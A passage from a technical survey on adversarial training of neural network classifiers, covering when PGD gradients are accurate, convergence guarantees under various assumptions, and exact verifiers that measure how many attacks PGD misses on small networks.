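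PGD will rarely land exactly on the ridge, and a near miss also gives the wrong gradient. If the attack stops just below $\theta$, the gradient is again $-2$. If it stops just above, the gradient is $1-3+6=4$, which has the right sign but is four times the right size. A smooth activation avoids this jump. If the sharp ridge $-3|\delta-\theta|$ is replaced by the rounded one $-3\sqrt{(\delta-\theta)^2+0.01}$, the gradient at the maximizer is 1, and a miss of 0.001 on the low side changes it only to 0.97. So in this example, a nearly exact search gives a nearly correct gradient for smooth networks, but may not for ReLU networks.

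The errors on the two sides of the ridge can cancel. If PGD stops below the ridge as often as above it, the slopes $-2$ and 4 average to 1, the correct slope. Random starting points and the many images in a batch should push training some way toward this average. But if the attack's step size or fixed number of steps makes it systematically stop on one side, averaging would not remove the resulting bias.

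## What can be proved when the maximizer is only approximate

On a deep network, PGD stops short of the highest loss by an unknown amount, a case Danskin's theorem does not cover. Proofs that cover it need extra assumptions about the shape of the loss. If the loss curves downward as the perturbation changes, a nearly worst perturbation gives nearly the right gradient. If it instead curves upward as the weights change, the gradient can be badly wrong, but the resulting harm over a whole training run is limited. Deep networks satisfy neither assumption, and small examples show how training can go wrong without them.

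### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier needs no search, because one FGSM step finds the worst perturbation. Let the label $y$ be 1 or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w^\top x$, with the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y w^\top x})$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers the margin $y w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon|w_j|$ for every coordinate $j$. The robust loss therefore has a formula,

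$$\phi(w)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With the perturbation held fixed, the weight gradient is $-s\,(yx-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w))$, where $s$ is the probability of the wrong class under attack. Differentiating the formula gives the same vector wherever no weight is zero, so adversarial training of a linear classifier is plain gradient descent on the robust loss.

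Gradient descent can still increase the loss if its steps are too long. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed linear classifiers trained with constant steps of any size, assuming that some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation. The direction of the weights then converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin, and on any fixed dataset the robust loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. However, the robust loss may rise at infinitely many steps, whereas in ordinary training of the same classifier the loss eventually falls at every step.

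Features smaller than $\varepsilon$ cause the trouble. When such a feature has a positive weight, the attacker pushes the feature past zero, so the gradient step lowers the weight and may make it negative. The attacker then pushes the other way, and the weight jumps back. Take one example with label 1 whose first coordinate is 2 and whose other 100 coordinates are 0.1, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the step size be 1. Starting from zero, the weight on each small coordinate goes to 0.05, $-0.199$, 0.401 and 0.001, while the robust loss goes from 0.693 to 0.974, 9.04, 10.89 and 0.0006. The loss rises over the first three steps because the hundred small overshoots together outweigh the gain on the large coordinate. From the second step on, no weight is zero, so each step uses the exact gradient of $\phi$.

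Feng and Paudice give an extreme example of this mechanism. For any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, they construct a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above a constant that depends only on $\varepsilon$, whatever the step size. The dataset is a single example with $16T^4+1$ coordinates, or about 16 trillion for 1,000 steps. This rules out a speed guarantee that holds for all datasets, but it doesn't show how fast image classifiers train.

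Larger updates to the classifier between attacks do more damage. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a procedure that fully refits a linear classifier after each attack instead of taking one gradient step. The attacker and the classifier alternate, each playing its best response to the other's last move. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yw^\top x)$, plus a penalty on large weights.

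Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in one class and $-0.1$ in the other, and $\varepsilon=0.3$. If its weight is positive, the attacker shifts the first class's average to $-0.2$ and the second's to 0.2, so the refitted classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the averages to 0.4 and $-0.4$, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on such a feature never keeps the same sign two rounds in a row. With enough of these features and a large enough penalty on weights, the weights never converge. In their experiment on synthetic data, alternating between attacking and refitting produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on clean inputs and zero robust accuracy. They computed the robust accuracy exactly from each point's distance to the decision boundary. They also prove that minimizing the closed-form robust loss directly gives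 these features zero weight.

Every attack in this procedure is exact, so the failure comes from the weight update. With the perturbation $\hat\delta$ held fixed, the loss $g(\theta,\hat\delta)$ equals $\phi(\theta)$ at the current weights and is never above it elsewhere. A short step stays where the two functions nearly agree, but a complete refit goes to the minimum of $g$, where $\phi$ may be high. Standard adversarial training takes one short step per attack, so the result does not show that it fails. But the weights in the 100-feature example flipped sign for the same reason that the refit fails here.

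### From a loss gap to a gradient error

Suppose the search returns a $\hat\delta$ with $g(\theta,\hat\delta)=\phi(\theta)-\Delta$. The loss gap $\Delta$ gives a bound on the gradient error under two assumptions. First, the loss is $\mu$-strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it curves downward in every direction at least as sharply as $-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2$. Second, the gradient with respect to the weights is $C$-Lipschitz in the perturbation, so moving $\delta$ by a distance $r$ changes $\nabla_\theta g$ by at most $Cr$.

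A strongly concave loss has a single maximizer $\delta^*$, and

$$g(\theta,\hat\delta)\le g(\theta,\delta^*)+\nabla_\delta g(\theta,\delta^*)^\top(\hat\delta-\delta^*)-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\hat\delta-\delta^*\|^2.$$

The middle term is at most zero, because otherwise a small move from $\delta^*$ toward $\hat\delta$ would raise the loss. So $\Delta\ge\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\hat\delta-\delta^*\|^2$, which puts $\hat\delta$ within $\sqrt{2\Delta/\mu}$ of the maximizer. The Lipschitz assumption then gives

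$$\big\|\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\hat\delta)-\nabla\phi(\theta)\big\|\le C\sqrt{2\Delta/\mu}.$$

With $C=2$, $\mu=1$ and a loss gap of 0.02, the error is at most $2\sqrt{0.04}=0.4$. To see whether the step still descends, write $\hat v$ for the computed gradient and $e$ for its error, so that $\nabla\phi=\hat v-e$. The slope of the robust loss along $-\hat v$ is

$$-\nabla\phi^\top\hat v=-\|\hat v\|^2+e^\top\hat v\le-\|\hat v\|\big(\|\hat v\|-\|e\|\big),$$

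which is negative whenever the error is shorter than the gradient used. If the computed gradient has length 1 and the error is at most 0.4, the slope is $-0.6$ or steeper, and a small enough step lowers the robust loss.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Let $g(\theta,\delta)=2\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ with $\delta$ between $-3$ and 3, which has $C=2$ and $\mu=1$. The maximizer is $\delta^*=2\theta$ and the true gradient is $4\theta$. At $\theta=1$, a search with a loss gap of 0.02 returns a gradient between 3.6 and 4.4, so a small enough descent step still lowers the robust loss. At $\theta=0.05$, the maximum is 0.005, at $\delta^*=0.1$, and the true gradient is 0.2. A search that returns $\hat\delta=-0.1$ also has a gap of 0.02, but it gives a gradient of $-0.2$, and the step raises the robust loss. The same attack can therefore be adequate when gradients are large and useless near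 a minimum. Because the bound grows with the square root of the loss gap, making it ten times smaller requires a gap a hundred times smaller.

### FOSC

Nobody can read off $\Delta$ during training, since that would require the true maximum. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a substitute that needs only the input gradient at the perturbation found. Their first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is the largest further increase that a straight-line extrapolation of the loss predicts within the perturbation set:

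$$\mathrm{FOSC}(\hat\delta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\,(\delta-\hat\delta)^\top\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y).$$

Only the term $\delta^\top\nabla_x L$ depends on $\delta$. When the limit is $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, the best $\delta$ moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in FGSM, and the term becomes $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This gives the closed form

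$$\mathrm{FOSC}(\hat\delta)=\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1-\hat\delta^\top\nabla_x L.$$

FOSC is never negative. It is zero where the gradient vanishes or where every coordinate has moved by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.

In the two-coordinate classifier that illustrated PGD, $\varepsilon=0.10$ and PGD started from the perturbation $(0.08,-0.05)$, where the gradient was $(1.20,-0.40)$. FOSC there is $0.10\times1.60-(0.08\times1.20+0.05\times0.40)=0.044$. The loss rose by 0.045, close to this value, as PGD moved from there to the corner, where FOSC is zero.

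The true loss gap is slightly larger than FOSC because the logistic loss is convex in the input. For a concave loss, FOSC is an upper bound on the gap, since the loss lies below its linear approximations. If the loss is strongly concave, a FOSC of $F$ also puts $\hat\delta$ within $\sqrt{F/\mu}$ of the maximizer, which limits the gradient error to $C\sqrt{F/\mu}$.

### Convergence theorems and their assumptions

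Wang and colleagues use this to prove that training converges approximately. They assume that the gradients with respect to weights and inputs vary smoothly, that the loss is $\mu$-strongly concave over each example's whole perturbation set, and that minibatch noise has bounded variance. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most $F$, then with a suitable step size, the squared gradient norm of the robust loss, averaged over $T$ steps, is at most $2C^2F/\mu$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

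More training does not remove the second term. With $C=2$, $\mu=1$ and $F=0.02$, that term is 0.16, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.4. Training is therefore guaranteed to reach weights where the robust loss is fairly flat, but the loss there may not be low, and individual steps may not lower it.

No ReLU network satisfies the strong concavity assumption, because the cross-entropy loss is convex in the perturbation wherever no ReLU switches. The dip in the loss that Mądry and colleagues saw between two maxima is also evidence against it, because a concave function cannot dip between two points. Strong concavity is not necessary for solving the inner maximization, since the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the perturbation and can still be maximized exactly.

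Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the inner problem concave by changing it. Their attacker may move an input any distance but pays for the movement:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\big\{L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2\big\}.$$

Suppose the input gradient of the loss changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance. The loss curves upward by at most $B$, and subtracting the penalty contributes downward curvature of $2\gamma$, so for $2\gamma>B$ the difference is strongly concave with $\mu=2\gamma-B$. Gradient ascent then converges quickly to the single maximizer, and training converges to a nearly flat point of the penalized robust loss, with a leftover error proportional to the search's loss gap. The network needs smooth activations because no finite $B$ exists with ReLUs. Sinha and colleagues show that finding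 the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

In return, the method gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which PGD never does. If an attacker's squared movement averages at most $\rho$ per example, the average training loss under attack is at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the average penalized loss. This bound is weak for the usual perturbation sets. An attacker who moves each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 has a squared movement of 70.6, so the bound is at least $70.6\gamma$. Unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.03, that is more than 2.30, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

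A large $\gamma$ also makes the attacker weak. At the maximizer the slope of the penalty equals the slope of the loss, so the attacker moves a distance of $\|\nabla_xL\|/(2\gamma)$, which is less than $\|\nabla_xL\|/B$. If $B=5$ and the gradient has length 1, that is less than 0.2 for the whole image. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue that for real networks, a penalty large enough to guarantee concavity keeps the perturbed images so close to the clean ones that adversarial training turns into ordinary training. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, upper bounds on the slope alone reach about a million, and the curvature is at least as hard to bound. Sinha and colleagues ran into the same problem on MNIST. When they trained against a stronger attacker, the inner problem stopped being strongly concave for over 10% of the data,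 and they wrote that their approach then "becomes a heuristic just like the other approaches".

Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, weaken concavity to the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\delta g(\theta,\delta)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(\phi(\theta)-g(\theta,\delta)\big)$$

at every $\delta$. The input gradient can then be small only where the loss is near its maximum. Unlike strong concavity, the condition allows several tied maximizers, the case in which a step against one of them can raise the robust loss. Under the condition this cannot happen, because all the tied maximizers have the same weight gradient. When the weights move a little, a new maximizer appears close to each old one, so any of the old ones gives the correct slope of $\phi$, and the slopes must agree. In the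 loss $3\theta-(\delta_1+\delta_2-\theta)^2$, for instance, every point on the line $\delta_1+\delta_2=\theta$ is a maximizer, and the weight gradient is 3 at all of them. The loss gap also shrinks by a constant factor with each ascent step, so a few more steps buy a lot of accuracy.

The theorem assumes that $\delta$ is unconstrained, but adversarial training confines it to a box of radius $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the fact that the input gradient is zero at a maximizer, which is usually false when the maximizer is on the edge of the box. Nouiehed and colleagues note that over-parameterized deep networks satisfy the theorem's condition, but that result is about the loss as a function of the weights. Adversarial training would need the condition to hold for the loss as a function of the input.

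### Failures without concavity

Suppose the loss has two peaks over the perturbation set, and their heights depend on a single weight $\theta$ as $1+\theta$ and $0.9-3\theta$. At $\theta=0$ the robust loss is 1, and an attack that returns the second peak has found 90% of the maximum. The gradient at that peak is $-3$, while the true gradient of the robust loss is 1. A descent step of size 0.1 using the attack's gradient moves $\theta$ to 0.3. This lowers the attacked peak from 0.9 to 0 but raises the robust loss to 1.3. Smaller steps also raise the robust loss, by three times the step size. A better attack would not necessarily help. If the second peak were $0.999-3\theta$, an attack that found 99.9% of the maximum could still give a gradient of $-3$.

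Strong concavity rules out this example because it allows only one peak. Without strong concavity, two perturbations with nearly the same loss can be far apart and have very different weight gradients.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give an example in which the step does nothing at all. Their network is a single ReLU with a squared loss, trained on one data point with input 0 and target 0, and the attacker may change the input to any $x'$ between $-1$ and 1:

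$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le x'\le1}\max(\theta x',0)^2.$$

At $\theta=1$ the maximizer is $x'=1$, where the loss is 1 and the weight gradient is 2. At the clean input $x'=0$, the loss and its gradients with respect to the input and the weight are all 0. An attack that starts there stays there, and the weight does not change. FOSC is also zero at this point, even though the point minimizes the loss.

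A random start helps. PGD climbs to $x'=1$ from any positive starting point but gets stuck at a negative one, because the loss is zero everywhere to the left of the origin. Half the starts give a gradient of 2 and half give 0, so the weight shrinks at half speed on average. With ten restarts per step, all ten would fail in only one step out of 1,024 on average.

For losses with kinks in the weights, Liang and colleagues state a more general form of Danskin's theorem, in which the subgradients of $\phi$ are the weighted averages of the loss's subgradients at the maximizers. The theorem allows kinks like the one in $|\theta|$ but not like the one in $-|\theta|$, and ReLU networks can have both. It also requires at least one exact maximizer, so it does not cover a search that finds only approximate ones.

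### The smaller-region argument

Mądry and colleagues address the objection that PGD finds only local maxima by arguing that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller region $\mathcal S'$ of the perturbation set. Danskin's theorem applied to $\mathcal S'$ then shows that the gradient gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss over $\mathcal S'$. If the perturbation found is a true adversarial example, a step in that direction lowers the loss there, which is progress toward a robust model.

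The claim about $\mathcal S'$ is correct. In the two-peak example, let $\mathcal S'$ be a region around the second peak. The highest loss in that region falls from 0.9 to 0, but the robust loss, which is the highest loss over all of $\mathcal S$, rises. The argument also applies equally to good and bad attacks, because any perturbation, even a random one, is the global maximizer over the region that contains only itself, and a small step against its gradient lowers the loss at that point.

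The region may also change from one step to the next. This happens in the two-peak example if the step size is 0.1 and the attack finds at least 90% of the maximum but returns the second peak whenever that is high enough. At $\theta=0.3$ the peaks are 1.3 and 0, so the attack has to return the first. Its gradient is 1, and the next three steps take $\theta$ to 0.2, 0.1 and 0. At $\theta=0$ the attack returns the second peak, and the next step takes $\theta$ back to 0.3. Each of the four steps lowers the highest loss in the region it was taken for, but $\theta$ ends where it started. A proof of progress would also have to show that an update against one region does not undo the updates against the others, and Danskin's theorem does not imply this.

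### Convexity in the weights

In this example, with very short steps, $\theta$ stays just above 0, where the robust loss is 1. The minimum robust loss is 0.975, at $\theta=-0.025$, where the peaks are equally high. Training stalls only 0.025 above the minimum because both losses are linear in $\theta$, and therefore convex.

If $g$ is convex in the weights, then for the current weights $\theta$, any other weights $\theta^\circ$ and the gradient $\hat v$ at the perturbation found,

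$$\phi(\theta^\circ)\ge g(\theta^\circ,\hat\delta)\ge g(\theta,\hat\delta)+\hat v^\top(\theta^\circ-\theta)=\phi(\theta)-\Delta+\hat v^\top(\theta^\circ-\theta).$$

This is the subgradient inequality with a slack equal to the loss gap. It requires no assumptions about how the loss depends on the perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use it to prove a convergence result for the penalized problem, and the same argument works for a box. After $H$ steps of suitable size, the robust loss at the average of the weights exceeds the minimum by at most $GD/\sqrt H$ plus the average loss gap, where $G$ bounds the length of the gradients and $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. With $G=D=1$, 10,000 steps and an average gap of 0.02, this bound is 0.03. Here the loss gap is added directly, without a square root, and the bound does not involve $\mu$.

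Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect the conclusion to carry over to non-convex losses near a local minimum, but it can fail elsewhere. Let the first peak have height $1+\theta$ and the second $0.95+\theta-0.05\sin(40\theta)$, which is never more than 0.1 below the first. Suppose the attack always returns the second peak. Starting from $\theta=0$, training with small steps settles at $\theta\approx0.026$, a local minimum of the second peak's height, where the robust loss is 1.026. At $\theta=-0.9$, the robust loss is only 0.1.

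### Guarantees for wide and two-layer networks

A very wide network is almost linear in its weights near its random starting point, so the loss is almost convex in the weights there. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) use this in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* to prove a convergence theorem for deep ReLU networks whose weights are projected back into a neighbourhood of the starting point after every step. If the network is wide enough, then at some step of training the attack loss on the training data comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest robust loss available in that neighbourhood. The required width is polynomial in the depth and the input dimension, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 128, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536.

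Gao and colleagues' theorem compares the trained network's loss under the training attack with the robust loss of the best network. It holds for any training attack, even one that returns every input unchanged, in which case it guarantees only a low loss on clean data. They remark that a stronger training attack gives a stronger guarantee. They conclude in their abstract that adversarial training "finds a robust classifier", but this follows only if the training attack is close to exact. They also show that a robust classifier exists near the starting weights, but their proof of this needs a width exponential in the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) removes the exponential width and the projection step for ReLU networks, but it also bounds the loss only under the attack used in training.

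Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee that covers the true worst case, but for a much simpler problem. Their network has one hidden layer of any width, made of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. The attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\nu$. During the attack, PGD maximizes the reflected loss $-\ln(1+e^{z})$, which is concave in the margin $z$, instead of the usual $\ln(1+e^{-z})$.

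They prove that if some allowed perturbation makes the network wrong by a margin of at least $\beta$, with the weights scaled to unit length, then the wrong class's probability at the worst perturbation is at most twice its probability at the one PGD finds, plus a term that shrinks as PGD takes more steps. Combining this with a bound on the loss at PGD's perturbations, they show that training makes errors with a margin of at least $\beta$ as rare as desired, on new examples as well as on the training data. In their standard scaling, $\beta$ must be at least $2\nu(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.02 for $\nu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.9$. Starting from smaller output weights can make $\beta$ arbitrarily small.

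The data must be linearly separable with a margin larger than $\nu$. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data do not require a neural network, since a linear classifier could classify every example correctly under every allowed perturbation.

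## How close PGD comes to the true worst case on small networks

The convergence results above depend on how far PGD's loss falls short of the true maximum. Nobody can measure that shortfall on a large network, but on a small ReLU network a program can compute the maximum exactly. Researchers who did so found that PGD usually finds an attack when one exists, but on most of the networks they tested, it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the images that an attacker could have made the network misclassify.

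### Solving the inner maximum exactly

A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network's outputs are linear in the input, and each unit's state gives a linear inequality that the input must satisfy. Maximizing a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Solving one program for every on/off pattern and keeping the largest answer gives the exact maximum.

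The quantity to maximize is $s$, the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The network misclassifies the input when $s>0$. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{s})$, so the perturbation with the highest $s$ also has the highest loss.

Take a network with one hidden ReLU, and let the attacker choose $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ between $-1$ and 1:

$$s(\delta)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta_1+\delta_2)-1.5\,\delta_2-2.$$

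If the unit is off, $s=-1.5\delta_2-2$, which is at most $-0.5$. If it is on, $s=2\delta_1+0.5\delta_2-2$, which reaches 0.5 at $(1,1)$. The true maximum is therefore 0.5, so an attack exists and the robust loss is 0.974. PGD finds this attack only if it starts where the unit is on. From any other start, which happens for half of all random starts, it moves $\delta_2$ to $-1$, leaves $\delta_1$ alone because the gradient there is zero, and stops with $s=-0.5$ and a loss of 0.474. FOSC, which measures how much further first-order information could raise the loss, is zero at that stopping point, so it does not detect the missed attack.

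A network with 100 hidden units has about $10^{30}$ patterns, far too many to try one by one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead gave each unit a yes-or-no variable $a$. If the unit's input $h$ must lie between $l$ and $u$ for every allowed perturbation, these constraints force its output $r$ to equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$:

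$$r\ge0,\qquad r\ge h,\qquad r\le u\,a,\qquad r\le h-l\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

The constraints force $r=0$ when $a=0$ and $r=h$ when $a=1$. A linear program with some integer variables is called a mixed-integer program, and mature commercial software exists for solving these.

Such software saves work by computing bounds. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem is an ordinary linear program again. Every real on/off setting is still allowed, so the relaxed maximum is never below the true one. In the example, $h$ lies between $-2$ and 2, the relaxed program allows $r$ to be as large as $(h+2)/2$, and the bound on $s$ is 1.5, although the true maximum is 0.5.

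If the constant in $s$ changes from $-2$ to $-3$, the true maximum drops to $-0.5$, so the network is robust on this input. The relaxed bound is 0.5, which is too loose to prove it. Splitting the problem into the "off" and "on" cases gives maxima of $-1.5$ and $-0.5$, which prove robustness because both are negative. A bounding verifier stops after the relaxed bound and leaves some inputs undecided. An exact verifier keeps splitting units, one at a time, and drops each case whose bound is below zero. This is branch and bound, and as *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes it, the search ends when the bounds prove the property or when it finds a real violation in one of the cases.

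### Why the method stops at small networks

In the worst case, branch and bound has to examine exponentially many patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that even deciding whether an attack on a ReLU network exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves that problem, or finds the worst perturbation, efficiently in every case.

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why finding the exact worst case is hard. The task in 3-SAT is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_1-x_2)$ outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The expression $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so it penalizes fractional values. Summing these terms over all clauses and variables gives a network whose output reaches zero,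 within the box of radius 0.5 around the point where every $x$ is 0.5, exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast attack that always found the worst case in this box would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A yearly competition now tests verifiers on networks of this kind, using the same problems, hardware of equal cost and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. A deliberately simple baseline, which relies on PGD to find violations, produced valid solutions to 34 of the 50 solvable puzzles.

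The hardness result is about ReLU networks in general, including contrived ones, so a trained classifier may be much easier to verify. The difficulty depends less on the total number of units than on how many can switch between active and inactive within the perturbation set. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 units at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The network trained on PGD examples had an average of 546 units per image that could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. The network trained to lower an upper bound on the worst-case loss had an average of 121, and the solver took 3.5 seconds.

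### The first exact comparisons

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared a gradient attack with exact answers on a fully connected MNIST network with 24 units in each hidden layer. For each of 10 images and each of the 9 wrong labels, they looked for the smallest change per pixel that produces that label, instead of fixing $\varepsilon$. The attack was the Carlini-Wagner method. Like PGD, it takes many gradient steps, but it minimizes the size of the change. They then used the Reluplex solver to search for anything smaller, to a precision of 0.001.

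On the ordinarily trained network, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases, in which the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a copy trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, it finished 81 cases, with averages of 0.211 and 0.193. The gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum, averaged case by case, was about 12% on both networks. This is reassuring, because the gap should have grown if adversarial training had mainly hidden attacks from gradient methods.

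In many instances the attack did much worse than its average, and the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% below its answer. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the improvement over the attack ranged from 21% to 47%. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Starting the attack with a small step in the right direction fixed this, but random starting steps did not help much.

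Carlini and colleagues also measured the effect of adversarial training. In the 35 cases that the solver finished on both networks, training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This is direct evidence that PGD training can give real robustness, since the exact distances do not depend on any attack. However, the distance shrank in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%. The sample is also small and excludes cases in which the solver ran out of time.

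Tjeng and colleagues tested PGD itself, at fixed values of $\varepsilon$ and on the full test sets. Their solver searched for a misclassified input within the perturbation set, with a time limit of 1,200 seconds. The error rates in the table also count images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The last column, calculated from the others, covers only images that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can make it misclassify, and gives the share of these that PGD missed. "Bound-trained" marks networks trained to lower an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

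| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Clean error | Error under PGD | Error found by solver | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 200 units, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, bound-trained | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Same design | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Same design | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Same design | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
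| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, bound-trained | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | at least 15% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, bound-trained | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | at least 18% |

The solver settled every image for the MNIST networks in the table, so its figures for them are exact. PGD missed 71 of the 572 vulnerable images on the PGD-trained network, or 12%, close to the 11% it missed on the bound-trained network at the same $\varepsilon$. The two networks differ in design, though, and the PGD-trained one was trained against a larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.15.

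PGD does worse as $\varepsilon$ grows. Using a single random start per image, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was much nearer than $\varepsilon$, and that its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached $\varepsilon$. When the closest adversarial example is nearly $\varepsilon$ away, the misclassified inputs probably fill only a small part of the perturbation set, and few starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues noted that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples sit just inside the limit, so that it looks robust under PGD.

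### Missed attacks and time-outs

Papers often report a network's robust accuracy under PGD next to its proved accuracy, the share of inputs that a verifier has shown to be safe. The difference can be large, but only part of it is known to be PGD's failure. On some of the inputs that make up the difference, an attack exists and PGD missed it, and on the others the verifier ran out of time, so nobody knows whether an attack exists.

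Tjeng and colleagues trained a small convolutional MNIST network on PGD examples. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, its error under PGD was 4.10%, and the solver could prove only that the true worst-case error was at most 7.21%. Of the 311 test images that make up the difference, the solver found attacks on 11 and timed out on 300.

Many of the time-outs probably occur on robust inputs. For a one-layer network of 500 units trained with a different upper bound, the solver proved that the adversarial error was between 14.36% and 30.81%. When Tjeng and colleagues set most of the network's smallest weights to zero, the clean error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the proved range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. If the pruned network behaves like the original, the solver had been timing out mainly on images that no attack could flip.

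Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The standard test networks for branch and bound are still modest, with 512 to 6,756 units in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). But in the 2026 competition the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of 200 questions about CIFAR-100 networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, within 100 seconds each. Those networks were trained with the same kind of bounds that verifiers compute, which makes them easier to verify than their size suggests. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those questions let the attacker change only a few pixels.

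Even for networks built for verification, the true robust accuracy can remain very uncertain. Ladner and colleagues report results for six seven-layer image classifiers trained on a mixture of attack loss and upper bounds. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. For the wider CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon=2/255$, it proved 60.28% of images safe and timed out on 14.33%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. At $8/255$, only about 1.3% of images timed out, but the proved accuracy was about 35%.

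PGD does well on the images that verifiers can settle. In four sets of image-classification questions from the 2026 competition, the best verifier on each set found a total of 210 attacks, and the simple PGD baseline found 205. This comparison probably overstates how well PGD does, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 set deliberately kept some images that they knew to be vulnerable, about 18% of the total, quite possibly from running attacks themselves.

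A harder test of PGD comes from two small vision transformers, trained mainly on PGD examples, at $\varepsilon=1/255$. The test's designers removed every image on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a quick bound could prove safe. This left 200 images on which PGD might have missed an attack. No verifier found one. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the images safe, and another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, although it gave ten invalid answers elsewhere in the competition. So heavily restarted PGD missed no attack on at least 123 of these images. Training attacks are far weaker, with around ten steps and one start.

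Better verifiers have also closed part of the gap without any change in the attack. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) considers perturbations of limited Euclidean size. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, its verifier proved more than three times as many images safe as two earlier branch-and-bound methods did. On a small adversarially trained MNIST network, its proved accuracy nearly reached the accuracy under PGD, so PGD can have missed attacks on only a small share of images.

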